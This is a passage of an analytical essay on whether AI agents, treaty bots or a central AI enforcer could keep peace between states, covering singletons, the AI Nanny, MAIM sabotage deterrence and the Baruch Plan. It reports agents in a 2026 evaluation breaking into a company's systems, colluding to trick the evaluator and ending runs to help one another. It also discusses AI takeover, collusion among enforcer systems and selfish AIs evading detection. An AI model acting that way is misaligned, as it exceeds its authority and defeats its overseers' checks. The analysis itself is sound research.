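The simplest way for B to get around the agents is to replace them. B could run the approved agents until the day it wanted to attack, then load a version not bound by the treaty. Continuous checks might reveal the change, but perhaps only hours before the attack. Routine updates would make the change easier to hide, because developers release new models often and inspectors would have to approve each one. Freezing the approved version would solve that problem, but it would leave both states with older systems than those of countries outside the treaty.

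A government could also use people in place of AI agents that refuse to break a treaty. If AI clerks had refused to help Germany bring back conscription in 1935, the government could have hired human ones. Refusal therefore protects A only to the extent that B depends on its AI agents. B would still attack if its human soldiers could win with a probability above 0.43. Today's armies could fight without AI agents, so for now the proposal would do little to prevent an ordinary invasion. It would do more if states came to rely on automated armies that they could not quickly replace.

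B might leave the agents in place and dispute what the treaty means, or which obligations still exist, as members of the Security Council did over the sanctions on Iran. B could also lie to them about the facts. An agent that may fight only in self-defence depends on its government's sensors and reports to know who attacked first. Or B could divide the work so that no single agent was responsible for the breach. One agent might move fuel, another plan routes and a third select targets, and each could conclude that its own task was lawful.

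The last route is to operate a second system in secret, either in a hidden data centre or under the name of a private company. Maas and Olasunkanmi think large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, spies and anyone who can study the electricity grid. But a state could hide an existing model more easily than the training of a new one, because running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training a leading model.

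Most of these escapes take time and leave some trace, so treaty-following agents could at least give A a warning. In the four-period example, though, a warning in the second period would come too late, because A would already be the weaker side.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Treaty-following agents could also fail without any plot by their government. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duclaux and colleagues, reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describe agents working together to trick the evaluator.

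Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Checking each agent separately could miss behaviour that appears only when several cooperate.

Nobody had designed these agents to follow a treaty, and the incident happened in an evaluation of hacking skills, where some aggression is expected. But a developer's limits on a task are usually simpler than a treaty, and OpenAI had good reason to want its agents to obey them. On this evidence, a state could not be 90 per cent sure that a rival's agents would keep to a treaty in a war. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider current agents too unreliable for this and have later systems in mind.

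### Treaty bots

If a state cannot be trusted to control the agents that bind it, a machine that belongs to neither side could enforce the treaty instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where third-party "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two countries. They mention the bots only briefly and do not specify what powers the bots would have. They also suggest that the countries might instead verifiably restrict their own automated armies to obey the treaty, which is close to the treaty-following proposal.

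A deposit could fill the gap. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done what they promised, among the commitment devices that could be adapted for AI agents. In the four-period example, B would have to leave a treaty bot holding assets worth more than the 0.8 that B gains by cheating, and the bot would hand them to A after a breach. If the bot detected only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed 1.6, the total B receives from the split over all four periods.

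MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss treaty bots as both an opportunity and a danger. Such an agreement could continue indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. The same technology would let a single state commit to retaliating against an attack, whatever the harm to itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can also serve extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a state could make a powerful threat by binding itself to start a war unless its neighbour gave up a province. If the neighbour had already bound itself never to yield, neither government could stop the war.

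A deposit also has to be somewhere B cannot reach. Money in a foreign bank might qualify, but the things that matter most to a state, such as its territory and weapons, are inside its borders. By the second period, B is strong enough to take back what it has pledged, unless the treaty bot has enough force to stop it.

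## A single AI system with the power to punish aggressors

A treaty bot with enough force to stop B from taking back its deposit would be a central enforcer. Human guarantors cannot coerce the strongest state without a world war, and they often ignore known breaches. Supporters of such an enforcer think it could avoid both weaknesses.

A superintelligent enforcer might be so much stronger than any army that even the strongest state would lose quickly, with few deaths. It would have no territory to gain, and its designers could make it punish every breach, so no government could hope that it would ignore one to protect a trade deal. Once governments believed this, they would rarely test it. In the four-period example, B would keep to the 60:40 split because breaking it would leave B worse off, and A would have no reason to attack first. States could then give up most of their weapons. The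 enforcer could also physically stop a leader who did not care about punishment.

Most of this follows if the enforcer really is that strong, accurate and certain to act. Critics doubt that any machine could be.

### Machines that keep the peace in fiction

Novelists and film-makers explored the idea before philosophers did. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. Small errors in their plans turn out to be deliberate attempts to deprive political opponents of jobs and influence, because the Machines have calculated that people would be worse off if the Machines were removed. War can now be avoided without force, but nobody can check the Machines' judgement.

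In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), robot police keep the peace among several planets by force. Klaatu, a visitor from space, explains that the planets created the robots and gave them a power over aggressors that nobody can take back. The robots attack at the first sign of violence, and the penalty is too terrible for anyone to risk. They will destroy the Earth if its people carry their violence into space. Klaatu is not concerned with how people treat each other at home, so the robots would not stop a war confined to Earth.

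In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, joins forces with it, and uses the missiles to blackmail both governments. It offers humanity an end to war under its rule.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, expressed a related hope in a 1965 paper. Barrat quotes its opening sentence in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He did not propose a machine police force. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and wrote that "survival" should probably read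 "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

### Singletons and vulnerable worlds

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the most general form of the idea, a singleton that can defend its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxes and borders. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that harm every state but that no state can end alone.

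Bostrom imagines that a machine singleton could be a "subtle enforcer" that guarantees security but that people hardly notice from day to day. This is the most attractive version of the central enforcer, because states would keep their own laws and lose only the ability to attack each other. But he simply assumes that the machine is too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart. His definition of a singleton covers what it could do, but does not explain how a machine would use its power against a particular state. He also warns that people living under a bad singleton would have no better-run country to flee to or learn from.

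In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason why the world might need such a power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics research would only delay the discovery, and governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal.

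Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably stop states from harming each other, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

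The danger most relevant to peace between states is what Nick Bostrom, in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", calls a "safe first strike", a technology that lets whoever attacks first win safely. Surveillance inside each country would do little to reduce this danger and might increase it, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. His remedy is a global institution that bans the weapons, inspects every state, and might keep a nuclear arsenal in case one of them rearmed. He is right that the solution is "trivial" once effective global governance exists, but almost all the difficulty lies in making global governance effective.

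To stop individuals from causing mass destruction, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight cities would still be destroyed.

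Neither remedy requires an AI to be in charge. The hypothesis supports much stronger enforcement, but using an AI to provide it only if people could not.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described such a machine in more detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would have a fixed set of goals and a strong inhibition against changing them, and would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's main aim was to hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely. In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence permanently. His list of goals for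 the Nanny does not mention war, although the goal of helping to abolish involuntary death would presumably cover it.

Goertzel thought a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that keeps its good intentions while it repeatedly redesigns itself. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

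The way AI has developed since then favours their objection. Goertzel expected the first advanced systems to have explicit goals that programmers could write down. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if it closely copied the brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading models do not copy the brain, but they learn their behaviour through training, and their developers understand only part of what the models have learned.

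### Torres's case for machine government

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, goes further than Goertzel and argues that a friendly superintelligence is the only plausible way out. The argument has roughly these premises:

1. New technologies are giving individuals and small groups destructive power that once belonged only to states.
2. Some of them would use it even if they expected to be caught.
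3. Mass surveillance by states will not solve the problem, because the same spread of power weakens states' ability to enforce their laws.
4. No other human institution could solve it either.
5. A friendly superintelligence that governed the world could.

Torres concludes that, as far as anyone can now tell, the world needs a "supersingleton" run by a superintelligent machine. It would rest on a new social contract made after the singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence. Torres therefore argues that researchers should prioritise the control problem, the problem of ensuring that such a machine benefits people.

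The forecast that destructive power will spread is plausible, but the record so far is mixed. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group is believed to have had one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed, and the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. But past failures are weak evidence about weapons that may become much easier to make. There is less doubt that some people would use them, since suicide attackers already accept certain death.

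The claim about states seems too strong. A government can suffer terrible attacks and still have working police, and new technology improves surveillance as well as weapons. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could contain a considerable share of the threats from individuals. He also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine, and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. These would protect against only some threats, but Torres's conclusion holds only if no combination of such measures would be enough.

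A friendly and sufficiently powerful superintelligence could keep the peace almost by definition, but it might come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some of the challenges created by rapid technological progress will arrive before a superintelligence that people can trust to deal with them. People would then have to rely on human institutions to survive the most dangerous years, and if those institutions succeeded, there would be less reason to replace them.

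Even if all five premises were true, they would support few conclusions about war between states. Torres is concerned with attackers outside government, some of whom have nothing to lose, whereas governments risk their cities, their armies and their own survival. The nuclear powers have so far deterred one another from using their weapons. Watching eight billion people for signs of a plot is also a different task from defeating an army.

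### Five steps from an attack to a penalty

Suppose drones set fire to a port in State B. They took off from State C, and their engines came from State A. An enforcer would have to complete five steps to punish anyone.

The AI system would first have to detect the attack, and to prevent the damage it would have to detect the drones while they were still in crates. As in treaty monitoring, AI would probably help most with detection.

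The enforcer would then have to work out who was behind the attack. It could be C's government, A's intelligence service, or rebels based in C. B might also have attacked its own port to create a pretext, as the SS did in 1939 when it staged a raid on a German radio station just before Germany invaded Poland. Intercepted messages would help, unless the culprit knew the enforcer was listening and planted false ones.

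Next, the enforcer would have to judge whether the attack was aggression. If B had been blockading C for weeks, C could claim self-defence. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes both bombardment and blockade. Under it, the first use of force is evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may conclude otherwise in light of other circumstances. Even if perfect sensors showed who fired first, the enforcer would still have to decide how much that should count.

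It would also have to choose a response, such as demanding compensation, freezing C's foreign assets, jamming its military communications, destroying the drone base or seizing the commander. The penalty would have to be harsh enough to deter the next attack without falling on people who had no part in this one.

Finally, it would have to apply force, which requires aircraft, robots or people in the right place, working against a state that may resist.

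If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all five succeed 59 per cent of the time. An enforcer that had to physically stop B's attack would need to succeed about 98 per cent of the time at each step to give A the 90 per cent confidence it needs in the four-period example. Deterrence requires less reliability, because a larger penalty can make up for missed breaches.

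### How large the penalty must be

A state that cares only about its gains and losses will keep an agreement if

probability of punishment × severity of punishment > gain from breaking the agreement.

B gains 0.8 from a breach, so if it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty threshold is 1.6, as before. If the enforcer punishes nine breaches in ten, a penalty of 0.9 is enough.

The enforcer will also punish some innocent states by mistake, so deterrence depends on how much cheating raises B's chance of being punished. If that chance is 50 per cent when B cheats and 10 per cent when it complies, cheating adds 40 percentage points, and the penalty must exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.0, which is as much as B could expect to get from the war itself. With any higher rate of false alarms, the minimum penalty would be greater than that expected gain.

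The calculation also holds only if whoever decides to attack suffers the penalty. If the enforcer fines the state, a leader who wants glory may pass the loss on to taxpayers. An AI system that could trace orders and money might punish the leader instead, by seizing his property or cutting off his communications with the army. This would be better than sanctions that make a whole population poorer, but it would not deter a leader who expected to die for the cause. In that case the enforcer would have to prevent the attack, and would again need to succeed at all five steps.

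### Threats that carry themselves out

States also have to believe that the enforcer will act. Once a state has attacked, punishing it will not undo the attack and may kill people who had no part in it. A humane enforcer might therefore choose not to punish, and the state could predict this before attacking.

Threatening a harsher penalty may not help if B doubts that the enforcer would impose it. Suppose the enforcer detects half of all breaches. If it threatens a penalty of 10 but B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it would follow through, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than B's gain of 0.8. If B is certain that the enforcer would impose a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is enough to deter B.

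Goertzel's Nanny would have trouble making such threats. It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. That is a reasonable safeguard against tyranny, but most people would probably oppose a penalty that killed large numbers of civilians. A government could therefore use its own population as a shield, and the Nanny could deter it only with penalties that most of humanity would accept.

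The alternative is an enforcer that cannot choose to withhold punishment. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to sensors across the United States that would destroy all human life if it detected, for example, five nuclear explosions there. No enemy could doubt the threat, because nobody would be able to call it off. Kahn used the machine to show that certain retaliation is not enough to make a deterrent acceptable, since one fault or misunderstanding would kill everyone. He did not think any government should build it.

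The Soviet Union built a more cautious system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Planners had considered a fully automatic version but left the final decision to people. Because Perimeter could retaliate even after the leaders were dead, it gave them less reason to fire at the first warning, which might be false. But the leaders kept it secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

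An enforcer's designers would face the same choice about whether humans must approve its penalties. If a human council had to approve every penalty, B could hope to delay or intimidate the council, or win over some of its members, as states already do in the Security Council. Without that approval, punishment would be more certain for an aggressor, but also for an innocent state after a false alarm.

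The most workable design is probably an AI system that automatically imposes limited, reversible penalties, such as freezing assets, but needs human approval to use lethal force. Its weakness is that a state might accept those penalties to gain a province it badly wanted.

### Intelligence and physical power

An enforcer also needs the means to impose a penalty. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* argues that fears about artificial general intelligence rest on three linked fallacies, one of which is that a machine with superior powers of calculation would also have unlimited physical power. Mueller is responding to the fear that AI will take over the world, but the objection applies equally to an AI meant to enforce peace. To stop a navy, such a system would need ships, missiles or some other physical means, however well it understood that navy. A journal version of Mueller's argument, *Artificial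 General Intelligence*, appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI and points out that its definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. If "superintelligence" means a machine that can do anything, then it could disarm a great power, but this follows from the definition and is not evidence about what real machines could do.

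One reply to the claim that software can never affect the physical world is that a machine could get people to act for it. Dictators have power because others obey them, not because they could defeat an army personally, and a very persuasive AI might also gain obedience. The reply is weaker for an enforcer of treaties, because rivals who know that the system is trying to persuade them have good reason to distrust it. States that had agreed to a neutral police force would also be unlikely to accept one that secretly manipulated their officers.

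Control of supply chains is a more promising answer. Modern armies need fuel, spare parts, computer chips and working payment systems. A system that managed most of world trade could withhold these from an aggressor without using force, much as Asimov's Machines might have done. But shortages take time to weaken an army, and an aggressor can stockpile beforehand or win quickly. The largest states, which would be hardest for a guarantor to coerce, can also make more of what they need.

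Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the enforcer, because some can survive an attack. Suppose a state has eight missile submarines at sea, and the enforcer has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each one before it fires. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will survive. To be 99 per cent sure of disabling all eight, the enforcer would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

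The state might not need to fire. It could threaten to destroy a foreign city unless the enforcer lifted its penalties, and an enforcer that cared about people's lives would have to take the threat seriously. The enforcer could safely ignore the threat only if it could shoot down nearly every missile. Better sensors and interceptors, perhaps designed by AI, might eventually make this possible, but the enforcer would still have to find submarines at sea and destroy missiles that their owners were constantly improving. Until it could, its threats would work mainly against states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector.

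Proxy war and sabotage pose a different problem, because the enforcer must decide how small an act to punish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming rebels in another country can be an unlawful use of force without amounting to an armed attack. If the enforcer punished only armed attacks, states would give more weapons to rebels abroad. Punishing every act of sabotage would mean punishing some state most of the time.

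A fixed threshold would also allow a state to advance in small steps. If B could gain 0.05 from each act too minor to punish, sixteen such acts would gain it 0.8, as much as openly breaking the agreement. An AI enforcer could keep a running total of these acts and punish the pattern, which human institutions do badly. But it would need to attribute each act reliably, and states usually make such acts hard to trace.

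Some people will answer that AI has repeatedly done things sceptics thought were far off. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that in about a decade AI went from distinguishing pictures of cats and dogs to making photorealistic images, writing code and predicting protein structures. In 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems during a test. This record is a good reason not to assume that today's limits on AI will last, but it consists mainly of work done on computers, where a system can try something millions of times. A fleet of interceptors takes years to build, and its builders would have few chances to test it against a determined enemy.

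Progress of this kind would help most with gathering and analysing information. Someone would still have to supply the weapons. If states were willing to give one body enough weapons to defeat any army, human staff with good software could perhaps do much of the enforcer's work. A superintelligent machine would then mainly add speed and certainty.

### One ruler or many

A group of AI systems might keep order together, so that no single system held all the power. Hendrycks calls this an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

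Hendrycks proposes such a system as a remedy for competition between AIs. He argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever AIs help them beat their rivals, and that the most successful will tend to be selfish. For example, an AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid being caught, so the second will usually do better. Even if some developers build unselfish AIs, less scrupulous ones may displace them. A group of cooperative AIs would need enough combined strength to restrain the selfish ones.

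A group of AI systems could make fewer mistakes than a single system when judging whether a state is an aggressor. Suppose five systems judge each case, and a penalty needs the votes of three. If each system wrongly accuses an innocent state 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the group does so less than 1 per cent of the time. If the systems shared training data, however, they could make the same errors, and the group's error rate could rise towards 10 per cent.

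The group's independence would be hard to preserve if each of five great powers supplied one of the systems. Each system might protect the state that built it, and a rule requiring them all to agree would recreate the Security Council veto. The systems might also collude against all five governments. Hendrycks's argument about selection also applies within the group, since a member that secretly favoured its own state could give that state an advantage over the others.

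A group of machines that reliably acted together would itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because a singleton can contain many independent agents. Dividing power among several machines might therefore protect people if one failed, but it would still leave those people under a single authority.

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues simulated how a sovereign might arise in a small society of language-model agents that needed food to survive. The agents could farm, trade or rob one another, and an agent under attack could resist or give in. At first they fought constantly. Over time they submitted to a single sovereign, and the society became peaceful and more cooperative, much as Hobbes would have predicted.

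The result is weak evidence about states. The text used to train language models probably includes many accounts of Hobbes's theory, so the agents may have been repeating what they had learned from it. The researchers also wrote the rules that made submission possible. The sovereign was one of the agents, and no agent had a weapon that could survive its owner's defeat and destroy the winner.

Hobbes did not think sovereigns needed a sovereign above them. He argued that individuals need one because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, for instance while he sleeps. Rulers also live in a state of war with each other, but their subjects can still work and prosper behind defended borders. His argument would extend to states if a new weapon let one state destroy another in a single surprise attack, a danger Bostrom calls a safe first strike.

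## How a central enforcer could come to exist, and why rivals might fight to stop it

Somebody would have to build a central enforcer, and it would protect nobody until it worked. A machine strong enough to end war could also win one for its owners, so other states would see its construction as the largest shift of power they had ever faced. They could not be sure that the owners would use it only against aggressors. Rivals might therefore start a preventive war to stop the project, even if its builders began it for the sake of peace.

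The bargaining model illustrates how strong this pressure could be. In a new version of the four-period example, a builder and a rival are equally strong in the first period, but from the second period on the builder has an enforcer that is certain to defeat the rival. War in the first period is worth 1.9 to the rival (half of the 4 at stake, less the 0.1 it loses by fighting). If the rival keeps the peace, it gets at most the whole of the first prize, worth 1, because afterwards it is too weak to insist on anything. The rival therefore attacks in the first period.

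The builder could promise that the enforcer would protect an even split, which would be worth 2 to the rival over the four periods. If the builder broke this promise after the first period, the rival would get only 0.5. The rival should refrain from fighting only if it is at least 93 per cent sure that both the builder and the enforcer will keep the promise.

The rival might also hold off because it doubts that the enforcer will work. Suppose that if the project fails, the two states remain equals and go on splitting the prize. The builder could then keep the peace by offering the rival the first prize, as long as the project had no more than a 40 per cent chance of success. The rival would also gain no more by attacking than by accepting the first prize if war were more destructive, reducing each side's payoff by 1 instead of 0.1. Nuclear powers are in something like this position, which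 is one reason much of the debate concerns sabotage rather than all-out war.

### One country or alliance in front

The most direct route to an enforcer is for one state or alliance to get so far ahead in AI that nobody can resist it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a version of this, the "entente strategy", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of computer chips, expand its AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than opposing a stronger coalition.

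Amodei's entente would be a central enforcer only if it came to act through a single AI system, and he did not propose letting a machine command the coalition's forces. But the plan would have the same transition problem, because it depends on China and Russia waiting while the coalition openly tries to outmatch them. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2024 that such a race would probably end with nobody in control of the AI, whichever side was ahead.

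Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down. In early 2025 he still wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) cites this remark as evidence of what AI companies intend. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (summarised by ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Slowing down is compatible with the entente, since a coalition can slow down and still stay ahead. But global cooperation would presumably need China's agreement early, whereas under the entente the democracies would seek it only after winning a clear advantage.

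A country might also come to dominate others through economic growth alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by an explosion in industrial output. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the resulting concentration of power among the main dangers. If a country with a quarter of the world's output doubled its production every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, it would produce about 90 per cent of the total after five years. It could then become a de facto world government without attacking anyone, because other states would depend on it for almost everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only if states make them before such growth begins.

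### Nuclear weapons and the fear of losing them

Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would give any state this much power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the American research organisation RAND, he argues that AI will not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attack meant to destroy every enemy weapon is a single event that nobody can rehearse, and many things would have to go right at once. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He adds that a superb arms industry does not give a country much ability to coerce a state such as North Korea, let alone take it over.

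If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack a state building an enforcer, but the enforcer could not coerce the nuclear powers. Only a project with a real chance of overcoming nuclear deterrence could do that, and it would also give rivals a good reason to start a preventive war.

The RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the true state of the technology. A government could therefore start a war to prevent an invention that would never have worked. Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack an American project. Its leaders might expect to copy the technology soon after it was built and put it to better use, in which case they would rather spy on the project than destroy it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system built by a private company.

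Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, answers that speed is dangerous because competitors already neglect safety to keep up. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but countries that fear sabotage have good reason to hide what they are doing.

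### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that does not want a war might settle for breaking the machine. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. It has four steps:

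1. A state seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, which would let it dominate the others.
2. Its rivals find out, mainly by spying.
3. They sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as missile strikes on its data centres if necessary.
4. Because the leading state expects this, it does not try to gain sole control in the first place.

The most important trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

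Under MAIM, states threaten to act before the danger arrives, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also point out that the threat of sabotage can deter a state even if that state would never learn who sabotaged it.

In proposing MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, and recommend planning because they think it would make the threats less dangerous. States could tell each other which activities would provoke a response, agree on how responses would escalate from mild to severe, and accept some inspection. They could also build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them heavily. If this worked, no state could build a central enforcer on its own, even for peaceful purposes, though rivals might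 still build one together.

### Can rivals see enough?

For MAIM to work, states need to know roughly how advanced their rivals' AI projects are. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and leaves little physical evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at a dozen or more laboratories at once. Spying on a project to see how dangerous it is also looks much like spying to steal it, so monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

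A state that is unsure how dangerous a rival's AI project is may sabotage a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. Missing a dangerous project would probably be much worse for the state, so it has reason to err towards sabotage. Suppose a rival's dominance would do the state 100 units of harm, while sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, would do it 10. The state should then attack if it thinks the chance that the project will lead to dominance is above 10 per cent. If it judges the odds correctly, up to nine in ten attacks at that threshold would hit projects that would not have led to dominance. Arnold adds that each side would know how the other was reasoning, and might attack early to avoid being attacked first.

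Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. They also argue that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspection. This is a fair defence of the recommendation, but it weakens the prediction, because states would need a clear view of each other's AI projects before the threats became stable.

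More openness also has a drawback. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three conditions for a stable balance of sabotage threats. States must be able to see each other's progress, they must be able to disrupt it, and a state that breaks out must need long enough to reach dangerous AI for others to react. The paper notes that weak security at AI companies would make progress easier to see, but would also let thieves take the models.

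### Can sabotage stay limited?

Critics also doubt that threats of sabotage would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If the project is worth 10 and sabotage would stop it 80 per cent of the time, giving up is worth nothing, while carrying on is worth 2 on average, less any other damage the saboteurs do. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten more than the project itself, which makes a wider war more likely.

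Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise spend on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods. Small attacks would also show the state that its rivals were serious before they tried anything worse.

That assumes the target interprets the attacks correctly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence works only if the main parties already believe in it, and there may always be someone who is unaware of it. The parties might also have very little time to understand each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different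 and much riskier.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the theory, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but they show that a theory can probably be wrong even when each step is likely. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical.

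Other analysts would rather make sabotage less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience is in tension with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience could prevent a crisis over a false alarm, but it would also make it harder to stop a state that really was trying to dominate the others.

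### The Baruch Plan

States could avoid the fight over who builds an enforcer by building it together. They tried something close to this in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. The plants would be spread among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have about a year's warning and plants of their own.

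President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that the new authority should be able to inspect and license all nuclear work, and that anyone who broke the rules should face swift and certain punishment. No state could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. Acheson thought the veto clause was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

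The order of the steps mattered as much as the powers. States would first agree on the system of control, including the penalties, and put it into operation. The United States would wait until then to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed.

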